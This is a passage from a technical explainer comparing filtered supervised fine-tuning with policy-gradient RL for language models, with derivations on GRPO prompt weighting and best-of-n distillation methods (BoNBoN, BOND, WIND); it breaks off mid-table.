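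The estimate is rough because gradients differ in length. In a softmax over two responses where the correct one has probability 0.9, subtracting the baseline $p$ increases the variance by a factor of 64, because the wrong response's gradient is nine times as long as the correct one's and the baseline gives it most of the weight.

### Several steps on the same samples

The exact equality holds for one step. RAFT and ReST take many steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy $\pi_\theta$ no longer matches $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the samples. Filtered fine-tuning carries on with the gradient

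$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

while a policy gradient has $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, either because it draws new samples or because it multiplies each old one by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Singh and colleagues call the source of the samples the key distinction between standard reinforcement learning and their own method.

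The filtered gradient is zero when $\pi_\theta$ equals the old policy restricted to correct responses and rescaled. In the example, where A is wrong, this puts 0.75 on B and 0.25 on C, the same three-to-one ratio as before. The policy gradient maximises only $p$, which does not depend on how the probability is divided among correct responses. It raises the logit of each correct response in proportion to that response's current probability, so the ratio of B to C rises above three to one.

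For infinitely small steps on the logits, the path can be solved exactly because $e^{-z_C} - e^{-z_B}$ stays constant along it. B is about 8 times as likely as C when $p$ reaches 0.9, and about 24 times as likely at 0.99. In this idealised case, the policy gradient reduces variety among correct answers more than one exact round of filtering does, and a baseline makes no difference. In practice, the filter fits a handful of samples rather than the whole distribution. If none of those samples is C, fitting them exactly drives C's probability to zero.

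Old failures are harder to reuse than old successes. Supervised learning on a success eventually stops because the log-probability cannot exceed 0, but reversing the update for a failure could push its log-probability down forever, since there is no minimum. Multiplying by the probability ratio $\rho$ weakens the push as the response becomes rarer, and PPO's clipping stops it once the probability has fallen by the fraction $\varepsilon$. Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need these safeguards because it trains only on successes.

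A filtered update can also use the importance ratio and clipping. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, add both to RAFT and call the result RAFT++, which still trains only on the highest-reward responses. RAFT differs from GRPO both in how it handles stale samples and in whether it uses failed responses. RAFT++ removes the first difference, so comparing it with GRPO is a better test of the effect of negative gradients, although the two still weight prompts differently.

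### The size of the reward

A checker gives every success the same reward, so a filter loses no information by weighting them equally. A learned reward model produces graded scores, and selection discards most of the information in them. The table shows the four responses to problem A, the pens problem from the earlier worked example, with their invented reward-model scores. The last three columns give the weight that each method puts on the response's gradient.

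| Response | Score | RAFT | Advantage over the other three | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| A4 (wrong) | 0.35 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.71 |

RAFT discards both A2, which scored only 0.05 below the best response, and A4, which is wrong. The policy gradient raises the probability of all three good responses and puts its largest weight on lowering the probability of A4.

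If all four scores lay within 0.01 of one another, the plain advantages would be tiny and the prompt would hardly affect the model. RAFT would still train on the winner at full weight. GRPO would in effect do the same, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps to the usual size. GRPO keeps the relative gaps within a group but discards their overall scale, which is a drawback if the gaps are mostly reward model errors.

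Supervised learning can keep reward magnitudes. Singh and colleagues point out that reward-weighted regression, an older method from robot control, fits their expectation-maximization framework with weights of $\exp(r)$ instead of a threshold. Like a filter, it never deliberately lowers a response's probability. Comparing it with a filter would show what the magnitudes contribute, and comparing it with a policy gradient would rule out discarded magnitudes as the cause of any difference. Experiments with a 0-or-1 checker can't show what the magnitudes contribute.

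### How much each prompt counts

Methods that update in the same direction on each prompt can still weight the prompts differently. For rewards of 0 or 1, Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the expected gradients of REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO all have the form $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt and $h$ is an increasing function. The factor $h'(p)$ is the weight given to a prompt with success rate $p$.

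If the method keeps every success, the multiplier is 1, as the calculation at the start of this section shows.

Suppose instead that the method keeps one randomly chosen success per prompt and skips the prompt if there is none. The chance of at least one success in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. The chosen response follows the policy's distribution restricted to correct responses, so its average gradient is

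$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}$$

Multiplying the two gives an expected update of

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Averaging over all of a prompt's successes gives the same expected update with less noise. The multiplier is 1 for $n=1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $n$ grows, so the expected update approaches the gradient of $\log p$, the quantity that exact expectation-maximization improves.

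The finite version also has a meaning of its own. Let pass@$k$ be the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^k$. An expansion set out in *RL2ML* (2026) shows that the update above is the gradient of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

With four samples, this filter therefore maximises pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and a quarter of pass@4. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that taking more samples per prompt only reduces the noise under REINFORCE, but also changes the objective when the method divides by the number of successes.

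In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's advantage are close to $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and subtracting $p$ has no effect on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\, S\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the same derivation, with the caveat that actual groups give only estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The last row of this table comes from Davis and Recht's general formula, which covers groups of any size.

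| Rule | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all successes, or REINFORCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep one success per prompt, $n=4$ | 3.44 | 1.88 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.69 |

Keeping one success weights hard prompts almost the same as large-group GRPO does, but on easy prompts GRPO's multiplier is three times as large. In groups of four, GRPO's multiplier is nearly constant across prompts, so it weights prompts much as REINFORCE does, with a larger step. This is because 66% of such groups contain no success when $p = 0.1$, and those groups give GRPO no gradient. Xiong and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, which is consistent with the last row.

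The table may seem to contradict a common description of GRPO as a method that concentrates on prompts of middling difficulty. Both are right, because $\nabla p$ itself shrinks at the extremes. Since $\mathbb{E}[S]=0$, one can rewrite it as

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{wrong}]\big)$$

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) uses this form. In it, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline has an effective weight of $p(1-p)$, and GRPO has one of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 at the three success rates in the table. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the same decomposition to explain why GRPO learns so little from very hard prompts. If a filter counts each prompt equally, its effective weight approaches $1-p$ as $n$ grows, so it favours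 hard prompts and nearly ignores easy ones.

It is less clear whether any of this affects results. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any choice of $h$ over plain $p$. With a single prompt, every increasing $h$ is maximized at the same point, and a model flexible enough to solve all the prompts would reach the same optimum under any of them. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the debate over the best loss function for classification, where the answer varies by task.

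The weighting seemed to matter when Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on arithmetic puzzles with a checker. The model began with a success rate of about 2.5%. Three schemes that favour hard prompts raised it to about 80%, while GRPO and two other symmetric schemes levelled off at about 74%. When training started from models that already solved 30% or 40% of the problems, the schemes performed about equally.

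This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of prompt weighting, because one of the three schemes uses a multiplier of $1/p$, like exact expectation-maximization, but also lowers the probability of every response in a group where all of them are wrong. Heckel and colleagues report that Davis and Recht's rejection-sampling method, which has the same $\log p$ objective but uses only successes, was less competitive. So the weighting alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

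The multipliers $h'(p)$ apply only when a checker gives each response one of two rewards. According to Heckel and colleagues, once rewards can take more than two values, GRPO's update is not the gradient of any function of the expected reward. With a reward model, one can therefore still compare the weights on individual responses, but not the multipliers.

### Groups with no successes or no failures

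The methods differ most visibly when every response in a group gets the same reward. The table gives the weight on each correct and each wrong response in a group of four. GRPO's weights come from a formula in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which gives each correct response a weight of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and each wrong response a weight of $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that is correct.

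| Correct responses | Rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | GRPO | Keep all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | wrong −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | correct +1, wrong −1 | correct +1.73, wrong −0.58 | correct +1, wrong 0 |
| 3 of 4 | correct +1, wrong −1 | correct +0.58, wrong −1.73 | correct +1, wrong 0 |
| 4 of 4 | correct +1 | 0 | correct +1 |

With rewards of +1 and −1, an update on a group of four failed responses lowers the probability of all four. On average, this update still points in the direction that increases the success probability $p$, since $-\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{wrong}] = \nabla p/(1-p)$. But $\nabla p$ is usually tiny when $p$ is near zero, while each response's contribution to the update keeps its full size, so the update is mostly noise. The probability removed from the four responses goes to other likely responses, most of which are also wrong.

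When every response sampled for a prompt is wrong, GRPO skips the group because every advantage is zero, and a filter with a checker skips it because none pass. A filter that keeps the response with the highest reward-model score for each prompt still trains on a wrong one.

Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE improved most when they removed groups in which every response was wrong, but Heckel and colleagues got good results with schemes that learn from these groups. The disagreement might be because Heckel and colleagues took only one step on each batch of samples, while Xiong and colleagues took several, and old failures are the samples that are risky to reuse. The models and tasks also differed.

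Neither GRPO nor the filter updates the model on groups with no successes, but they differ on groups with no failures. At a success rate of $p = 0.9$, about 66% of groups of four are entirely correct. GRPO makes no update on these groups. A filter that keeps every success trains on all four responses at full weight, which has little effect on $p$ and mostly shifts probability towards whichever correct wordings the model happened to produce.

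### Is GRPO just filtered supervised learning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the single-step equivalence and argues that the usual setup of reinforcement learning for language models makes GRPO reduce to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

Samineni and colleagues begin with the decision problem. In general, reinforcement learning deals with an agent whose actions change its surroundings in uncertain ways, and which has to work out which of its many actions led to a reward. When a language model answers a question, the state is only the text so far, and each action appends a token to it. The reward arrives at the end, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. They conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and a whole response is a single choice.

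They then simplify GRPO's objective in four moves:

1. Drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that other work found it had little effect.
2. Assume that the ratio $\rho$ stays within the clipping range, so that the clipping does nothing.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
4. Split the responses into correct ones, which share one positive advantage, and wrong ones, which share one negative advantage.

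The resulting update raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues note that standard filtered fine-tuning uses only the correct responses, but they also apply the name to a version that uses both correct and wrong ones.

The claim is persuasive mostly because of that extension. The algebra shows that GRPO's update is a weighted sum of supervised gradients, some with negative weights, but this is true of every policy gradient. In the experiments, the version that trains on both correct and wrong responses gives each correct response a weight of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. This is REINFORCE with rewards of ±0.5, and it filters nothing out. When it matches GRPO, the result suggests that GRPO's normalisation adds little to REINFORCE, but it doesn't show that training can work without making wrong responses less likely.

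The second move also leaves out the effect of the ratio inside the clipping range, where it still multiplies each gradient and equals 1 only on the first update after sampling. Samineni and colleagues drew five responses to each of 64 prompts at a time and updated on 8 prompts at once, so most of their updates used samples from a slightly older policy.

Training on correct responses alone, which is filtered fine-tuning in the usual sense, is a better test of the claim. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this method did about as well as GRPO with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it did slightly better than GRPO with the smaller model, but GRPO did better with the larger one. A checker supplied the rewards in every case. If GRPO were equivalent to filtered fine-tuning, the larger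 model should have done about equally well on Countdown under both.

Another version, trained only on wrong responses, did about as well as the others on GSM8K but much worse on Countdown, where the untrained models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In a single step on fresh samples, this version has the same expected gradient as the one trained only on successes. Their different results on Countdown are evidence that noise and stale samples can matter a great deal when successes are rare.

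Samineni and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that GRPO does not identify which tokens led to the reward, so its advantage over filtering can't come from that. They also identify a side effect of negative gradients that no filter shares. GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length, so each token in a 400-token mistake is penalised a quarter as much as each token in a 100-token mistake. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, and Samineni and colleagues think it explains part of the growth in response length that others have read as a sign of better reasoning.

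The reduction doesn't establish their further suggestion that current methods may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. A single update can act only on responses the policy has just produced, but the next batch comes from a changed policy, so the algebra for one step doesn't limit what the policy may write after many rounds.

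## The best-of-n distribution and how it is distilled

Filtered fine-tuning that keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses trains the model to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling. The distribution of best-of-$n$ responses has a simple formula, so one can calculate how well the model would do if the imitation were perfect. If a filtered method does worse than RLHF, this calculation helps determine whether best-of-$n$ sampling is itself worse or the model failed to imitate it closely enough.

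### The density, the win rate and the KL divergence

The formula uses a response's *rank*, the probability that a random response from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ scores no higher:

$$F(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y') \leq r(x,y)\big]$$

A response with a rank of 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the rank of a random reference response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

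Now draw $n$ responses and keep the best. Its rank is below $u$ only if all $n$ ranks are below $u$, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n u^{n-1}$ for the winner's rank, so the distribution of the winner is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\, F(x,y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling with $n=4$ makes the best response four times as probable as before, a median response half as probable, and a response at the tenth percentile 1/250 as probable.

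Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measure a policy by its win rate, the chance that its response scores at least as well as one from the reference model. A response of rank $u$ wins with probability $u$, so the win rate of best-of-$n$ is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Counting gives the same result. The $n$ candidates and the opponent are $n+1$ independent draws from the same model, and the opponent is the best of them with probability $1/(n+1)$.

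The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $\log(\pi_n/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over winners:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the integral equals $-1/n$. For $n=16$, the win rate is $16/17$, or 94.1%, and the KL divergence is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$ nats, up to rounding.

| $n$ | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
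|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

None of these numbers depends on the language model, the prompt or the quality of the reward model. If the reward model gave each response an arbitrary fixed score, best-of-16 would still win 94.1% of the time by those scores. A high win rate by the reward model's own scores shows only that the selection worked, and whether people would agree with the selection depends on the reward model.

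Real responses are discrete, and some are much likelier than others. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-$n$ returns $y$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. That has probability

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(x,y)^n - \big(F(x,y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^n$$

which is close to the continuous formula when $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is small. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier work treated $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence, until later proofs established that it is an upper bound. Gui and colleagues argue that the gap is negligible for open-ended text, where any single response is improbable.

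The formula can greatly overstate the divergence when a checker scores the responses, because all correct responses tie. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, best-of-64 returns a correct answer 99.9% of the time. The formula gives 3.17 nats, but the actual divergence is 2.29. However large $n$ becomes, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 10 = 2.30$, because more samples don't change a policy that already gives only correct answers in their original proportions.

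### Repeated rounds

Suppose training has distilled best-of-$m$ perfectly. The chance that one response from the new model has a rank below $u$, measured against the original reference model, is then $u^m$. If we draw $n$ responses from the new model and keep the best, the chance that it ranks below $u$ is $(u^m)^n = u^{mn}$. Best-of-$n$ applied to best-of-$m$ is therefore best-of-$mn$, as long as the reward model stays the same.

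Three rounds of best-of-4 are thus equivalent to best-of-64, with a win rate of 98.5% and a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, but they need only 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, but the total KL divergence is well above the sum of the three rounds, 1.91 nats.

Repeated exact distillation can make even very rare responses likely. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in a million tries, and the reward model ranks it first. After ten rounds of best-of-4, its probability would be about 65%. Expert iteration never directly lowers a response's probability, but this does not limit the reward it can reach.

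Actual training falls short for other reasons. A round supplies perhaps one winner for each of a few thousand prompts, and the network must generalise from these to every other prompt. Shortfalls also compound across rounds. If each round of best-of-4 achieved only the equivalent of best-of-2, three rounds would give best-of-8, and the win rate would be 88.9% instead of 98.5%. A one-in-a-million response will probably not appear among the samples, so its probability can rise only if the model generalises from similar responses.

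### In what sense best-of-n is near-optimal

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. Since a response of rank $F$ wins with probability $F$, the win rate is the average rank. The problem is therefore the RLHF objective with the rank in place of the reward, and its solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c F(x,y)}$$

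where a larger $c$ allows a larger KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ reweights the reference model by $F^{n-1}$ and the optimal policy by $e^{cF}$. The two curves have different shapes, but both put most of their weight on the top ranks.

Best-of-$n$ has nearly the same win rate as the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%, which Gui and colleagues found is the largest gap for any $n$. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, the figures are 94.13% and 94.12%.

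This result concerns win rates, which ignore how much better one response is than another. The exact solution of the ordinary RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, with the raw score in the exponent. Under this objective, best-of-$n$ can be well short of optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.24 and a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The best policy at the same KL divergence has an average reward of about 0.32. That policy puts more probability on the rare third response, whose reward is five times that of the second, while best-of-4 uses only the fact that it ranks higher. In this example, best-of-$n$ stays far from the optimum until $n$ is around 50.

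*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes a sampling rule that takes the size of the reward into account. It draws $n$ responses and selects response $i$ at random, with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

As the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero, this sampler becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. At a very high temperature, it returns the reference model's distribution. For a fixed $\lambda$, its distribution approaches the RLHF solution with $\beta = \lambda$ as $n$ grows, and the KL divergence from that solution to the sampler's distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 16$, the divergence is at most 0.09 nats. At low temperatures the bound is too loose to be useful, since a sharply peaked target requires finding the best responses.

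If a filter chose its training examples by this rule, its average update would weight each response by its normalised $e^{r/\lambda}$, much like reward-weighted regression. This would train the model toward approximately the same target as RLHF, without a negative gradient.

Whether win rate or average reward is the better goal depends on what the scores mean. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate for rewards learned from pairwise preferences, because they think such data determine only the order of responses. They accept that win rate is the wrong measure when the reward has an absolute scale and a big win should count for more than a small one.

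### Training on the winners

Best-of-$n$ sampling takes $n$ times as much computation as ordinary sampling at every use. Distillation moves that computation into training. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning in general as a way to do the computation for inference during training instead of on every input.

The obvious method is to sample winners and fine-tune on them, as RAFT does. This minimises the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the target distribution:

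$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\log \pi_n(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Minimising it means maximising the log-probability of the winners, as in the M-step of expectation-maximization. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result is exactly $\pi_n$.

With limited data, Gui and colleagues found this method inefficient, with only a marginal improvement over the reference model. It is inefficient partly because it discards the other $n-1$ responses. The case of $n=2$ shows how much a loser can add. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the gradients of the log-probability of the winner and the loser at the start of training, and let $g$ be the average of $S_w$. The average gradient over all samples is zero, so the average of $S_l$ is $-g$, and the average of the contrast $S_w - S_l$ is $2g$. The contrast's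 mean squared length is about twice that of $S_w$, so its squared signal-to-noise ratio is about twice as high. Training on one contrast is therefore about as informative as training on two winners, at least for the first step.

### BoNBoN: adding the worst response

Gui and colleagues' own method, BoNBoN, samples $n$ responses and trains on both the best and the worst. Its contrastive part comes from the best-of-$n$ formula. If $\pi_\theta$ matched $\pi_n$, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would be larger for the best response than for the worst by

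$$(n-1)\big(\ln F_{\text{best}} - \ln F_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

The average of $\ln F_{\text{best}}$ is $-1/n$, and the average of $\ln F_{\text{worst}}$ is $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$. The average gap is therefore

$$C_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is 18.15 nats for $n=8$. The contrastive loss is the squared difference between the actual gap and $C_n$. It has the form of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, but the formula fixes the setting that IPO users normally have to tune.

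Best-of-$n$ is only approximately the optimum of this loss, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the optimum. The loss sets the same target gap for every pair, while the gap under best-of-$n$ varies with the two ranks. For $n=2$, the exact optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2F}$, whereas best-of-2 is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, F$. The discrepancy matters little here, because the exact optimum has the form that maximises win rate at a given KL divergence, and its win rate is 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2.

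A more serious problem is that the contrastive loss constrains only the gap. Training can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, if the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other text, which in the experiments tended to be very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the best response. The supervised loss has a weight of 0.005 and the contrastive loss a weight of 0.995, which makes the two contribute about equally.

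The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, which Gui and colleagues first fine-tuned on human-preferred responses. The tasks were single-turn dialogue, with about 107,000 training dialogues, and summarisation of Reddit posts. They used one off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth to relabel the human preference data, pick the best and worst responses, and judge the final win rates. By design, the experiments test how well each method optimises a given score, not whether the score is right.

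The baselines were supervised training on the winners alone, and DPO and IPO trained both on the original response pairs and on the best and worst of eight samples. BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and unwanted change. On the dialogue task, its $n=8$ version won about 85% of the time, compared with 88.9% for exact best-of-8. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but only at settings that changed the model far more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length, which Gui and colleagues take as a reason not to rely on an explicit KL penalty.

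Comparing winners-only training with BoNBoN comes close to ablating the negative gradient, since both can use the same samples and reward model. BoNBoN's advantage was large, probably larger than the factor of two calculated above can explain. The training settings may have contributed. Gui and colleagues report a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is common for DPO-style methods but low for supervised fine-tuning. If they also used it for the winners-only model, that model may have needed a higher rate or longer training.

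Gui and colleagues did not include a PPO or REINFORCE baseline. They suggest that the reported advantage of online methods may be artificial, because an offline method can learn an almost optimal policy, but they leave testing this to future work.

### BOND: matching the distribution from both sides

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning directly. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted sum of the forward KL divergence and the *backward* one, which averages over the trained policy's own responses. This sum is a version of the Jeffreys divergence:

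$$(1-w)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + w\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

The forward part penalises a policy for missing responses that are likely under the target, which tends to spread the policy's probability widely. The backward part tends to concentrate probability on a few good responses, because it penalises those that are rare under the target.

The backward part turns out to be reinforcement learning. Substituting the best-of-$n$ density gives

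$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n) = -(n-1)\left\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ln F(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{n-1}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right\} - \ln n$$

The expression in braces is the RLHF objective, with the logarithm of the rank as the reward and a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Minimising the backward divergence maximises this objective, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, computed from samples of the current policy. A larger $n$ weakens the penalty, with $\beta$ falling from 1 for best-of-2 to 1/15 for best-of-16.

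The logarithm penalises bad responses heavily. For example, three responses with ranks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get rewards of −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30. Subtracting the mean of the other two rewards from each gives advantages of +1.39, +0.51 and −1.90, so the update pushes hardest to make the worst response less likely. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis, together with the use of ranks instead of raw scores, makes the method harder to exploit than standard RLHF.

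In practice, $F$ is unknown. Sessa and colleagues estimate it by counting how many reference samples the response beats. Errors in this estimate matter more as $n$ grows, because the density depends on $F^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, estimating a rank of 0.90 as 0.95 makes the target density too high by a factor of 2.25.

The first test of the mixture used XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The policy was a supervised T5 model, and the reward came from a model trained to predict whether the article supports the summary. The policy was trained to match best-of-8 with weights of $w = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$. The equal mixture ($w = 0.5$) brought the policy close to the best-of-8 distribution on both divergences, and raised the average log-rank about as much as the backward divergence alone did. The forward divergence alone raised it less. Results for best-of-4 and best-of-16 were similar.

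Forward-only training is supervised learning on winners, so this result is a second piece of evidence that training only on winners reaches the target less well. But the cause could be either the missing negative gradient or the source of the samples, since the forward part of the loss trains on samples from the reference model and the backward part trains on fresh samples from the current policy.

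Sessa and colleagues also used the composition rule. They distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 from an *anchor*, a copy of the policy that they updated every 1,000 steps, instead of best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ from a fixed reference model. The reward kept rising with the moving anchor, whereas with a fixed reference it levelled off, sooner for smaller $n$. The trade-off between log-rank and KL divergence was essentially the same in both cases, as the composition rule predicts.

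The practical algorithm, J-BOND, distils best-of-2 from an anchor whose weights are a running average of the policy's weights. For each prompt it draws two responses from the anchor and one from the current policy. The better anchor response becomes a supervised example. The policy's response gets a reward of $-\ln 16$, about −2.77, if it scores worse than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac14 \ln 16 = \ln 0.5$, the log of its rank, 0.5. On Gemma 7B, a Google open model, the running average gave the same reward as an anchor replaced every 50 steps, at a noticeably lower KL divergence.

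In their main comparison, Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on conversational prompts using a large learned reward model. They compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, which used two samples per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline, and was run at four KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than any of the REINFORCE runs and did not require choosing a penalty strength in advance. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

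This result supports best-of-$n$ as a target, but it doesn't show that filtering can replace reinforcement learning, because half of J-BOND's loss is a policy gradient on fresh samples. Its only non-zero reward is a penalty for bad responses. J-BOND also differs from the baseline in its moving anchor, its rank-based reward and its supervised term, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these produced the improvement. The vertical axis is the score from the reward model used in training, so showing that people prefer the resulting model's responses would take a separate test.

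### WIND: a cheaper route to the limit

Repeating best-of-$n$ indefinitely would leave a policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses. Pulling the policy towards the starting model prevents this. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which each new policy is a weighted geometric mix of the best-of-$n$ policy, the current policy and the starting model. With suitable weights, the process converges to an equilibrium of a two-player game, where neither player can gain by changing policy. A player's payoff is the average, over its policy's responses, of the log probability that a response scores at least as well as the opponent's, minus a KL penalty.

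The logarithm makes this game hard to optimise, so WIND (win rate dominance) replaces the log win rate with the win rate itself. Yang and colleagues prove that the two games have nearly the same solution when the KL penalty is small. In a toy problem with 20 prompts, 100 possible responses to each and random rewards, WIND and iterated best-of-$n$ converged to the same policy without the penalty. WIND converged slightly faster.

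Leaving the KL penalty aside, each WIND step aims at

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P_t(x,y)}$$

where $P_t(x,y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random response from the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the win-rate-optimal policy of Gui and colleagues, with the current policy as the reference. For $\eta = 1$, the log-probability of the best response should rise by 0.46 and that of the worst should fall by 0.54, so WIND also pushes losing responses down.

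The saving comes from how WIND estimates $P_t$. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a similar earlier method, samples several responses per prompt and compares every pair to estimate each response's win rate. WIND samples two and uses the result of their single comparison as the training target. One comparison is a very noisy estimate of the win rate, but the function that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, so the noise averages out over the dataset.

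Yang and colleagues ran three rounds each of WIND, SPPO and their own variant of J-BOND on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts per round. A learned preference model picked the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy after the third round on GSM8K, HellaSwag (commonsense completion) and MMLU (general knowledge). It also gives the change from the first to the third round in the MT-Bench score, for which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

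| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
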